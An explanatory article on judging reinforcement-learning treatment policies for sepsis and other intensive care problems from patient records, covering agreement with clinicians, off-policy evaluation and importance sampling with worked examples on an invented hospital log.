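# Judging clinical treatment policies from patient records: agreement with clinicians and off-policy estimates of outcome

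## Treatment policies, patient records and the missing experiment

A treatment policy is a rule that specifies which treatment, or what probability of each treatment, a patient in a given condition should get. A ward protocol that calls for a litre of fluid when blood pressure drops below a threshold is a simple example. Researchers now also derive policies from the records of past patients, usually with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that searches for the sequence of decisions with the best long-run result. They have done this for fluid and drug doses in sepsis, for mechanical ventilation, for chemotherapy and for insulin.

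Developers usually publish such a policy before any patient has been treated under it. They judge it on the same sort of records they derived it from, and they report two kinds of evidence. Agreement is the share of recorded decisions in which the policy recommends what the clinician did. Off-policy evaluation uses the records to estimate how patients would have fared if their clinicians had followed the policy. It is called "off-policy" because the records come from decisions made under a different policy, the clinicians' own.

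### Why the records come first

Reinforcement learning programs that play games or steer robots improve by trial and error. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, point out that trial and error in a hospital would expose patients to possibly harmful treatments, a risk that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. A formal trial needs some reason to expect a benefit. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, start from historical data because they do not want to experiment with patients' lives without evidence that the new strategy may beat current practice.

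In principle, researchers start with patient records and then run a trial, but they seldom run the trial. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from stored data. Three tested their policies in a prospective human trial and two used a simulated environment. The other 45 relied on old records alone. Prospective studies are also rare in intensive care research on AI in general. The review *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* cites a 2021 survey of 494 such studies, of which 18 were prospective.

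Old records cannot simply replace the trial, because each patient has only one recorded course of treatment. If a clinician gave a large dose and the patient died, the record doesn't show what would have happened with a small dose. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* with a sepsis policy built on a large language model, as earlier researchers did with simpler numerical policies. Models that only predict death are easier to check, because the records show whether each patient died, but not what would have happened under a recommended treatment the patient didn't receive.

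### The standard sepsis problem

Sepsis, organ failure brought on by infection, is the field's usual test case. Besides antibiotics, intensive care staff give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. Fluids can restore blood flow to the organs, but they also accumulate in the body, and vasopressors have risks too. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, note that clinicians still vary widely in how they manage the condition. Without this variation, the records could not be used to compare different treatments for similar patients.

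Studies in this field often use three public databases from the United States. MIMIC-III holds over 60,000 intensive care admissions in Boston from 2001 to 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022, and includes dates of death up to one year after the last discharge. The third, eICU, pools stays from many American hospitals. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time and found that 24 used MIMIC-III, seven used MIMIC-IV and four used eICU. Of the 31 studies that used reinforcement learning, 18 used MIMIC-III, so much of the evidence on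 learned treatment policies comes from patients in one city.

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers divide each stay into a sequence of decisions. Most use 4-hour steps, following the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which used 4-hour steps. The choice of step size can alter the results.

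The state is the description of the patient used to make each decision. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues used 47 measurements on 19,275 patients, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. Some researchers sort patients into groups with similar readings (the AI Clinician has 750 such groups), while Sun and Tang train a neural network to compress the patient's whole history into a short list of numbers. This step can change the resulting policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering program, learned a sepsis policy, and then repeated the process from four other random starting points. The new policies matched the first one's recommendations only about 26% of the time.

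The action is the treatment given during one step. Researchers divide the total fluid volume over the step into five levels and the highest vasopressor dose into five, with zero as the lowest level of each, which makes 25 possible actions. Sun and Tang's boundaries work out as follows for a 4-hour step.

| Level | Intravenous fluid over 4 hours | Highest vasopressor rate (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
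| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 mL to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 mL to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

Other groups, including Pei and colleagues, instead split the non-zero doses that clinicians gave into quartiles, so "level 3" does not mean the same dose in every paper. *medR* (2026) applies the grid to MIMIC-IV with 1-hour steps rather than 4-hour ones. The grid leaves out antibiotics and everything else that staff do for the patient.

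The reward is the score the researcher assigns to each outcome. In the standard set-up it is zero until the final step, when it depends on whether the patient survived. Gottesman and colleagues score +100 for survival and −100 for death; Sun and Tang score +100 and 0. Researchers must also decide which deaths to count. The 2018 cohort had a mortality of 21%, counting deaths up to 90 days after admission to intensive care. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports 1,881 deaths among 19,611 sepsis patients, or 9.6%, from the same database. Different rules for counting deaths probably explain much of that gap, and they can also lead papers to report different values for "the clinicians".

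One patient's sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_T)

Here s, a and r are the state, action and reward, the subscript is the step number, and T is the number of decisions. Sun and Tang follow each patient from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it. This covers at most 80 hours, or 20 decisions with one for every 4 hours.

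### Policy value

A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. A policy that chooses a single treatment in each state gives that treatment probability 1 and the others 0. Statisticians call much the same object a dynamic treatment regime. Wang and Tom (2025) define it in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* as a sequence of decision rules, one per decision point, each taking the patient's history so far and returning a treatment.

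The value of a policy is the average total reward that patients would collect under it:

V(π) = E_π [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1) ]

E_π is the average over trajectories that arise when staff treat patients according to π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the value depends only on mortality. If a fraction m of patients die, V = 100 × (1 − m) on the +100/0 scale and V = 100 × (1 − 2m) on the +100/−100 scale, so a mortality of 20% appears as 80 in papers that use the first scale and 60 in papers that use the second.

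Discounting makes a policy's estimated value depend on length of stay as well as survival. Gottesman and colleagues work through an example with γ = 0.95, a reward of ±100 and an average of 13 steps per patient. Since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51, a mortality of 21% gives a value of roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30. A policy under which nobody died would score only about 51, and a higher score would require shorter stays. Sun and Tang avoid this dependence by setting γ to 1 when they evaluate a policy, though they use 0.99 when they learn one.

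In a trial, researchers could find the average reward by treating many patients according to the policy and taking the mean of their rewards. The records instead contain trajectories from the clinicians' own pattern of choices, called the behaviour policy. Nobody wrote that policy down, so researchers have to estimate it, for example by finding patients in similar states and counting which treatments they received. The policy being judged is called the target policy.

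### What has to hold

Estimating the target policy's value from clinicians' records depends on three conditions, which statisticians worked out for causal questions long before anyone applied them to learned policies.

Consistency means that a patient who received the treatment the policy recommends had the same outcome that he or she would have had under the policy. This can fail when one treatment level covers a wide range of doses. The top fluid level in the table above includes both a patient who received 2.1 litres and one who received 5. If the policy's "level 4" would in practice mean about 2 litres, the second patient's outcome is a poor guide to what would happen under the policy.

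Overlap means that whatever treatment the policy recommends for a patient, clinicians sometimes gave it to similar patients. Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018 that learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians treat most such patients aggressively, so the records contain almost no examples of minimal treatment in these patients. Wang and Tom call the condition positivity and state it in a stronger form that covers every available treatment. Judging a single policy requires overlap only for the treatments it recommends.

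Having no unrecorded reasons for treatment means that the records contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. A doctor may raise a dose because a patient looks worse than the numbers suggest. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives this kind of clinical gestalt as an example of a factor missing from electronic records. If those patients also die more often, the larger dose will wrongly appear harmful. Gottesman and colleagues describe the same distortion, usually called confounding, in their 2019 guidelines. Severely ill patients may receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, so an analysis that ignores how ill they were will associate early fluids with harm.

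Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Researchers can look for gaps in overlap by counting how often clinicians gave each treatment to each sort of patient. No statistical test can establish that the records include every reason for treatment, so people who know the disease have to judge whether they do. Smit and colleagues consider consistency often plausible in intensive care and think the other two conditions are more likely to be violated. Only seven of the 79 studies in their review mentioned all three conditions, and 54 never mentioned overlap. Studies using reinforcement learning generally discussed the conditions less than other studies did.

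### A small invented log

The methods for estimating a policy's value are easier to follow, and their errors easier to spot, on a log whose true answers are known. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 800 with mild illness and 200 with severe illness, and staff give each patient either a low or a high dose of a drug. The state is the severity, the action is the dose, and the reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death. Each trajectory is one step long.

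| Severity | Dose given | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Low | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| Mild | High | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Severe | Low | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Severe | High | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| All | | 1,000 | 124 | 12.4% |

In the table, clinicians give the high dose to 10% of mild patients and 80% of severe ones. The example is constructed so that the dose makes no difference to mild patients and the high dose saves one severe patient in ten. It also meets all three conditions: each dose means one fixed amount, both groups include patients on both doses, and nothing except severity affects both the choice of dose and the chance of death. The counts match the underlying rates exactly, unlike those in a real log of this size.

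We can compare three target policies. Policy A gives everyone the low dose, policy B gives the high dose to severe patients only, and policy C gives everyone the high dose. The death rate is known for every combination of severity and dose, so we can calculate the expected number of deaths in a trial of each policy on these 1,000 patients. Under policy A, for example, 5% of the 800 mild patients and 50% of the 200 severe patients die, for a total of 40 + 100 = 140 deaths.

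| Policy | Deaths, mild | Deaths, severe | True mortality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' care | 40 | 84 | 12.4% | 87.6 |
| A: low dose for all | 40 | 100 | 14.0% | 86.0 |
| B: high dose for severe only | 40 | 80 | 12.0% | 88.0 |
| C: high dose for all | 40 | 80 | 12.0% | 88.0 |

The differences are small, as they often are when existing care is reasonable. Policy B results in four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than the clinicians' decisions, and the entire difference is among the 40 severe patients who received the low dose. Policy C does as well as B, although the two treat 800 of the 1,000 patients differently.

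## Agreement with clinicians: how it is computed and what it measures

Agreement with clinicians is much easier to compute than an off-policy estimate of outcome. It requires only the recorded treatments and the policy's recommendations for the same patients, not the patients' outcomes. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) lists it among the measures that acute-care papers commonly compare, along with estimated returns and predicted outcomes. But researchers use "agreement" for several different calculations, which can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

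### Ways of counting

Suppose the records contain N decisions. At decision i the patient was in state sᵢ and the clinician chose treatment aᵢ. If the policy recommends a single treatment π(s) in each state, the exact match rate is

M = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[π(sᵢ) = aᵢ]

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. On the 25-action sepsis grid, a match requires the same fluid level and the same vasopressor level.

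Some researchers also accept near misses, such as a recommendation within one level of the clinician's choice on each drug. If the policy and the clinicians both picked at random from the whole grid, they would match exactly 4% of the time and within one level 27% of the time. When doses are continuous, counting matches requires a tolerance. *Reinforcement Learning Assisted Oxygen Therapy for COVID-19 Patients Under Intensive Care* (2021) counts the policy as "consistent" with physicians if the two oxygen flow rates differ by less than 10 litres per minute, so 2 and 11 litres per minute would be consistent. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses no cut-off. Its score for each patient is one minus the average gap between recorded and proposed doses, after scaling.

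Many policies give probabilities rather than a single recommendation. For these, researchers can report the average probability that the policy assigns to what the clinician did:

P = (1/N) Σᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

They can also compare the two sets of probabilities as a whole. If μ(a | s) is the clinicians' policy, estimated from the records, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in state s is

D(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) log[ π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ]

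It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows without limit as the target policy puts weight on treatments that clinicians almost never choose.

Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, allows for matches that would occur even if the policy ignored the patient:

κ = (M − E) / (1 − E)

E is the match rate expected if the policy and the clinicians chose treatments independently, each keeping their overall treatment frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Medical researchers have long used it to measure agreement between doctors. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (Rhee, Kadri and colleagues, 2016) applied a version for many raters to intensive care specialists' classifications of five written cases.

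The strictest measure of agreement is the share of patients whose every recorded treatment matches the policy. This share falls quickly as stays get longer. A policy that matched each decision independently with probability 0.9 would match an entire 13-step stay about one time in four (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25), and one with probability 0.7 would do so about one time in a hundred. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues found that of 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, an average of 25 had received exactly what the learned policy recommended throughout. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment in each state matched only 167. The matched patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps for the first policy and 6 for the second, against 13 for all patients. These counts limit the effective sample size of some off-policy estimates.

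Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, reports several of these measures for two policies learned from MIMIC-III. One comes from implicit Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and the other from a variant that penalises combinations of state and treatment unlike those in the data.

| Measure | Standard policy | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match rate | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Average probability of the clinician's action | 0.574 | 0.568 |
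| Divergence from clinicians (lower is closer) | 0.0057 | 0.0052 |
| Match rate over the last few steps of a stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |

The standard policy is closer to clinicians on the first two measures and the variant is closer on the last two, although the gaps in probability and divergence are tiny. A developer could present either policy as closer to clinicians by choosing a single row to report.

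### How bins and untreated patients raise the rate

Match rates look high when clinicians make the same decision most of the time. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions about vasopressors alone, clinicians gave none 800 times and each of the four non-zero dose levels 50 times. A "never" policy withholds the drug from everyone. A "middle" policy treats exactly the patients whom clinicians treated, but always at level 2.

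| Way of counting | Never | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, five levels | 80% | 85% |
| Match within one level | 85% | 95% |
| Exact match, two levels (none or some) | 80% | 100% |
| Exact match, only the 200 treated decisions | 0% | 25% |
| Kappa, five levels | 0 | 0.57 |

For example, a policy that never gives a vasopressor to patients in shock could score 80% agreement with clinicians, or 85% if a difference of one dose level counts as agreement. Kappa and a separate count for treated patients both show that this agreement is misleading. The example is realistic, since *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) reports that only 35% of the patients in its MIMIC-III data ever received a vasopressor.

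The middle policy's score ranges from 85% to 100% depending on the bins. Bins based on quartiles also distort the score because a few patients receive very large doses. Gottesman and colleagues found that the typical doses in the lower non-zero bins were very close together, while the top bin covered a wide range. The score may therefore count nearly equal low doses as a mismatch and very different high doses as a match.

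A single agreement rate for combined decisions can hide large differences between the rates for each decision. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, learned a policy for when to take patients off a ventilator and how much propofol, a sedative, to give them. The policy matched clinicians on 99.7% of ventilator decisions, 54.2% of sedation decisions and 53.9% of the two together. The ventilator choice is only on or off and was recorded every ten minutes, so a rule that always left the ventilator as it was would probably score nearly as well. The sedation figure is more informative, though it depends on how doses were divided into four levels.

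Exact matching also treats every mismatch as equally wrong. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) relaxed a sepsis policy to allow any treatment whose estimated value was within 5% of the best. In half of the states, more than one treatment qualified, and the qualifying treatments often used similar amounts of fluid. If those estimates are right, many mismatches make little difference to patients.

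### From agreement to quality

Authors who use agreement to support a policy usually argue, though seldom explicitly, that the policy is good because clinicians are skilled and it mostly agrees with them. We can test this argument on the invented hospital log. Policy A (low dose for all) agrees with the clinicians on the 760 patients who received the low dose, B (high dose for severe patients only) on 880 patients (720 mild and 160 severe), and C (high dose for all) on the 240 who received the high dose.

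| Policy | Match rate | Kappa | True mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low dose for all | 76% | 0 | 14.0% |
| B: high dose for severe only | 88% | 0.65 | 12.0% |
| C: high dose for all | 24% | 0 | 12.0% |

C has by far the lowest match rate, yet its mortality equals B's and is two percentage points below A's. A's kappa of zero shows that its 76% match rate is no better than chance, but C's kappa is also zero. Like the match rate, kappa doesn't use outcomes, so it doesn't reflect C's lower mortality than A.

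Clinicians are surely skilled on average, but the argument holds only if each recorded decision was skilled. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* points out that fluid and vasopressor dosing in sepsis has no gold standard for scoring a decision. Li and colleagues asked three intensive care consultants to review ten patient histories and give their own doses, with a margin of uncertainty. Of the recorded doses, 13% for fluids and 3% for vasopressors fell outside all three consultants' margins. This was a small pilot, and the original clinicians may have responded to something missing from the data.

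Yu and colleagues counted a patient's care as expert if the patient needed a breathing tube only once and succeeded in trials of breathing unaided. They compared these patients with those who needed a tube more than once. The policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions in the expert cases and 63.4% in the repeat cases, so it agreed with clinicians more often where treatment had gone worse. Patients who need a second tube may be sicker, so the difference doesn't prove that their care was poor, but it does make the overall match rate a doubtful sign of the policy's quality.

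*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that its learned policy rated 69.9% of clinicians' recorded actions as suboptimal with 99% confidence, and presents this as a finding about the clinicians' treatment rather than about the policy. But if agreement with skilled clinicians counts in a policy's favour, disagreement on that scale should count against it.

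The second premise, that the policy agrees with clinicians, depends on the counting method and how developers build the policy. Yu and colleagues inferred their reward function from the clinicians' own choices. When they replaced it with three randomly weighted versions, joint agreement on ventilation and sedation fell from 53.9% to between 14% and 24%. A developer can raise agreement further by training a policy simply to copy clinicians. Pei and colleagues note that such imitation stays close to the recorded evidence but ignores outcomes, so it doesn't improve on existing practice.

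Even if both premises hold, agreement can support a claim that a policy is about as good as current care, but not that it is better. A policy that assigned the same probabilities as clinicians in every state would have the same patient mortality as current care. When agreement is only partial, the policy's mortality depends on what happens at the decisions where it and the clinicians disagree.

### Where a gain or loss comes from

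Let V^π(s) be the average future reward for a patient in state s whose treatment follows π from then on. Let Q^π(s, a) be the same average for a patient who receives treatment a now and whose treatment follows π afterwards. If π recommends one treatment per state, then V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π(s)). Rewards are undiscounted (γ = 1), and the state is assumed to contain everything relevant to both treatment and outcome.

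Take one recorded patient and write down, for each step t, the difference

V^π(s_t) − [ r_t + V^π(s_(t+1)) ]

Adding these differences over the whole stay makes the intermediate values cancel. What remains is V^π(s₀) minus the total reward that the patient actually had, since no reward follows the final step. Now average over all recorded patients. The starting values average to V(π), the value of the target policy, and the actual rewards average to V(μ), the value of the clinicians' policy. Among patients in state s_t who received a_t, the term in square brackets averages to Q^π(s_t, a_t). This gives the performance difference identity:

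V(π) − V(μ) = E_μ[ Σ_t ( Q^π(s_t, π(s_t)) − Q^π(s_t, a_t) ) ]

E_μ is the average over patients treated by clinicians. When the clinician did what the policy recommends, the two Q terms are equal and the decision contributes nothing. The policy's entire gain or loss therefore comes from the decisions where it differs from clinicians, each weighted by how much the difference changes the patient's expected outcome.

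The hospital log has one decision per patient, so the sum is easy to check. The dose affects only severe patients, and the high dose raises their chance of survival by 10 percentage points.

| Policy | Departures, mild | Departures, severe | Change in deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 × 0 | 160 × 10 points worse | 16 more |
| B | 80 × 0 | 40 × 10 points better | 4 fewer |
| C | 720 × 0 | 40 × 10 points better | 4 fewer |

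These totals reproduce the true mortalities. C departs from clinicians at 760 decisions and B at 120, but both make the same 40 changes that affect mortality. A departs at 240, and its 160 departures among severe patients cause 16 additional deaths. The match rate counts departures but does not weight them by their effect on mortality.

Without the weights, the disagreement rate barely limits how far a policy's value can be from the clinicians'. On the +100/0 scale, a single departure can change a patient's expected reward by at most 100 points, so A's disagreement rate of 24% guarantees only that its value is within 24 points of the clinicians'. The true difference is 1.6. With 13 decisions per patient, even a 10% disagreement rate gives a limit of 130 points, which is more than the whole scale.

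To find the weights, a researcher has to estimate Q, which means estimating outcomes after treatments that these patients did not receive. Wanjari averages Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) over the recorded decisions, using the algorithm's own fitted Q. The average is −0.0169 for the standard policy, which matches clinicians more often, and +0.0138 for the variant, which matches them less. The figures are not enough to judge which policy is better, because the recommendations and their estimated advantage come from the same fitted model. Zhao describes the distance between a policy and past practice as an indicator of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested. That is a more defensible way to interpret a low match rate than as a measure of harm.

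The identity also helps to interpret Gottesman and colleagues' clustering experiment. Re-running the same method from other random starting points reproduced only about 26% of the original policy's recommendations. When they sorted patients into 200 groups instead of 100, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

Policies that disagree in this way can still be equally good. On the hospital log, B and C agree on only 200 of 1,000 patients but have the same mortality. In the sepsis experiment nobody knows the weights, so the policies could be nearly equivalent, or some could be much worse than others. Either way, most of what each policy recommends depends on an arbitrary detail of the computation. A match rate with clinicians describes one run of the method, and another run might match them on quite different decisions.

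### Clinicians disagree with each other

Doctors don't all treat similar patients alike, so no policy that recommends one treatment per state can match every record. A policy gets the highest possible match rate by picking the most common treatment in each state, and that rate equals the average, over patients, of the largest μ(a | s). On the hospital log this maximum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88%, which B achieves. A second team of doctors with the same habits, deciding independently, would match the original records only 79% of the time, so judged by match rate alone, B would look more like the clinicians than this second team would.

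A hospital record contains only one team's decision for each patient, so it cannot directly show what another team would have done. Surveys fill part of this gap. In *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management* (2024), Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues gave 550 critical care clinicians in the United States written cases of sepsis with low blood pressure, with details varied at random. After the patient had received 1 litre of fluid, 55% of respondents would start a vasopressor. After 2 litres, 61% would give more fluid. A policy based only on the amount of fluid received could therefore match at most 55% of respondents on the first yes-or-no decision and 61% on the second. The survey also varied blood pressure and other findings, so a policy that used them could match somewhat more. Under 5% of the clinicians invited took part.

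In Gad, Elgazar and Laudanski (2025), *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, 83 staff at one academic hospital system chose treatments for the same two written cases over seven simulated days. A clustering program sorted them into three groups by treatment style. Thirty started fluids, antibiotics and vasopressors early and added more by the fifth day, 21 kept mainly to fluids and antibiotics, and 32 escalated rapidly with several kinds of treatment. No single policy could closely match all three groups, even though every respondent saw the same information.

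Clinicians may disagree most about the patients at highest risk. *Inter-clinician diagnostic agreement of shock etiology* examined the notes of 7,302 patients with shock in nine hospitals. For 18% of the patients, the clinicians never fully agreed in their notes on the cause. These patients died in hospital more often than the others (41.5% vs. 27.6%). Clinicians who disagree about the cause of shock are likely to disagree about treatment too, so a low match rate among the sickest patients could reflect disagreement among clinicians as well as a faulty policy.

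Studies of large databases suggest a similar limit. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained a neural network to predict clinicians' doses from the recorded state of 33,779 patients, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the doses given, especially for fluids. A model that Pei and colleagues trained only to imitate clinicians still spread its probability over about seven of the 25 treatments at a typical decision. Poor modelling or facts missing from the records could partly explain either result, but both are reasons not to expect agreement close to 100%.

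Park and colleagues also tested whether knowing the doses helped to predict how ill patients would be 6, 12 or 18 hours later, and found that it made almost no difference. Many departures from clinicians' doses might therefore have weights close to zero in the identity, at least for these short-term severity scores. The researchers acknowledge, however, that their models may have failed to use the dose information.

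### What a match rate is useful for

Agreement with clinicians is more useful as a check on a policy than as a measure of its quality. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that clinicians actually gave and policies fairly similar to the clinicians' own, so that overlap holds. A high match rate helps to establish this overlap. It also gives a policy some face validity, meaning that its recommendations look reasonable to people who know the field. Li and colleagues say that recommendations should be similar enough to clinicians' choices to seem safe, but different enough to improve care.

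Li and colleagues therefore measured acceptability separately from exact agreement. Their "C-score" is the share of consultants whose own margin of uncertainty includes a given dose. For fluids, the recorded doses scored 0.58, the AI Clinician's recommendations 0.62 and those of their new policy 0.64. For vasopressors, the scores in the same order were 0.70, 0.47 and 0.64, and 23% of the AI Clinician's doses lay outside all three consultants' margins. A single match rate for both drugs would have hidden the AI Clinician's low score for vasopressors. With three consultants and ten patients, the small differences for fluids are weak evidence that the policies differ in acceptability.

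A low match rate can reveal a mistake in how researchers set up the problem. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that decided only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The policy could identify patients who needed more care but had no other treatment to recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

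Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, limited where a policy could depart from usual practice so that doctors could review every departure. They searched 102,844 time points in intensive care records and found 19 groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whom clinicians treated in different ways. The policies make recommendations only for those groups and follow usual practice elsewhere. In one group with borderline low pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements, two of the three policies advised no treatment where clinicians tended to give vasopressors, which the researchers thought might be reasonable. Two of the policies also advised no treatment for the two groups with the lowest pressures. The researchers marked those cases for further investigation, because doctors may have judged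 treatment unlikely to help and the algorithm may have estimated the same.

Clinicians can also catch some errors at the bedside by disagreeing with a recommendation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward and showed them dosing advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice and made a third of it unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give them automatically. The unsafe doses were extreme by design, so doctors would probably miss subtler errors more often.

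## Importance sampling: reweighting the patients whose care matched

A match rate does not measure what happened to the patients. Counting deaths among the patients whose care matched the policy brings in outcomes, but the result can be misleading. Policy A recommends the low dose for everyone, and its true mortality is 14.0%, higher than the clinicians' 12.4%. Yet of the 760 patients in the hospital log who received the low dose, only 56 died, a mortality of 7.4%. This figure is low because clinicians gave the low dose mainly to mildly ill people, few of whom die on either dose.

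Importance sampling uses the same matched patients but gives some more weight than others, so that the weighted group resembles everyone the hospital admitted.

### Deriving the weights

The probability that a given trajectory arises under a policy π is a product. It multiplies the probability of the patient's starting state, the policy's probability of each treatment, and the probability of the patient's response to each treatment:

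P_π(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(r₀, s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

Under the clinicians' policy μ the product is the same, with μ in place of π. When we divide one by the other, every p term cancels, because a patient's response depends on the treatment and not on who chose it. What remains is the importance weight:

w(τ) = [π(a₀ | s₀) / μ(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × …

Researchers therefore need no model of how patients respond, only the two sets of treatment probabilities. If G(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, then

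V(π) = Σ P_π(τ) G(τ) = Σ P_μ(τ) w(τ) G(τ) = E_μ[ w G ]

where the sums run over all possible trajectories. The last expression is an average over patients whom clinicians treated, and the records contain a sample of those. With n recorded patients, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

The derivation fails without overlap, because some trajectories that π would produce never occur in the records and the sum misses them. It also fails if the records omit something that influenced both treatment and outcome, such as a sign of severity, because the p terms then no longer cancel.

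For a policy with one fixed recommendation per state, π(a | s) is either 1 or 0, so a single mismatch makes the whole product zero. A patient whose care matched at 19 of 20 decisions gets zero weight, the same as one whose care never matched. Only patients whose every treatment matched get a nonzero weight, which is 1 divided by the probability that clinicians would have chosen that sequence of treatments.

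Each patient in the hospital log has only one treatment decision. Clinicians gave the low dose to 90% of mild patients, so under policy A each mild patient on the low dose has a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. They gave it to 20% of severe patients, so each severe patient on the low dose has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Everyone on the high dose has a weight of zero. After weighting, the 720 mild patients on the low dose count as 800 and the 40 severe ones as 200, matching the mix of patients the hospital admitted. The 36 mild deaths become 40 and the 20 severe deaths become 100. The total is 140 deaths per 1,000 patients, so the estimate equals the true death rate of 14.0%.

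### Ordinary, weighted and per-decision versions

The weights on this log add up to 1,000, the number of patients, because the counts match the underlying rates exactly, which doesn't happen in real records. Suppose that by chance 44 severe patients had received the low dose instead of 40, and 22 of them had died. The weights would then add up to 800 + 220 = 1,020. Dividing by 1,000 would give a mortality of 15.0% and a survival rate of 87.0%, which add up to 102%.

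Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

V̂_W = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The example then gives 14.7% and 85.3%. Unlike the ordinary estimate, the weighted estimate always stays within the range of rewards that patients actually had. The ordinary estimate's error may be enormous in long stays. When Gottesman and colleagues applied ordinary versions to sepsis records in 2018, the results were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. They switched to weighted versions but warned that such extreme ordinary estimates are a reason to distrust the weighted ones too.

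This stability comes with bias. If only one patient has a non-zero weight, that weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome, so a policy that matched only one survivor would score 100, the maximum. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, trace the bias to the division by the sum of the weights. The bias shrinks towards zero as the number of records grows, so the weighted version is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer with enough data. The ordinary version is unbiased at any sample size, provided that the clinicians' probabilities are known. Papers sometimes confuse the two properties. For example, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) wrongly call weighted importance sampling unbiased in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*.

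Another refinement uses the fact that a treatment given on Tuesday cannot change a reward received on Monday. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

V̂_PD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_t γᵗ w_(i,t) r_(i,t)

Here w_(i,t) is the product of patient i's ratios from the start of the stay to step t. A weighted form divides by the sum of the patients' weights at each step. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) reports this form alongside the whole-stay version for sepsis policies, on the grounds that the per-step form can reduce variance in long stays.

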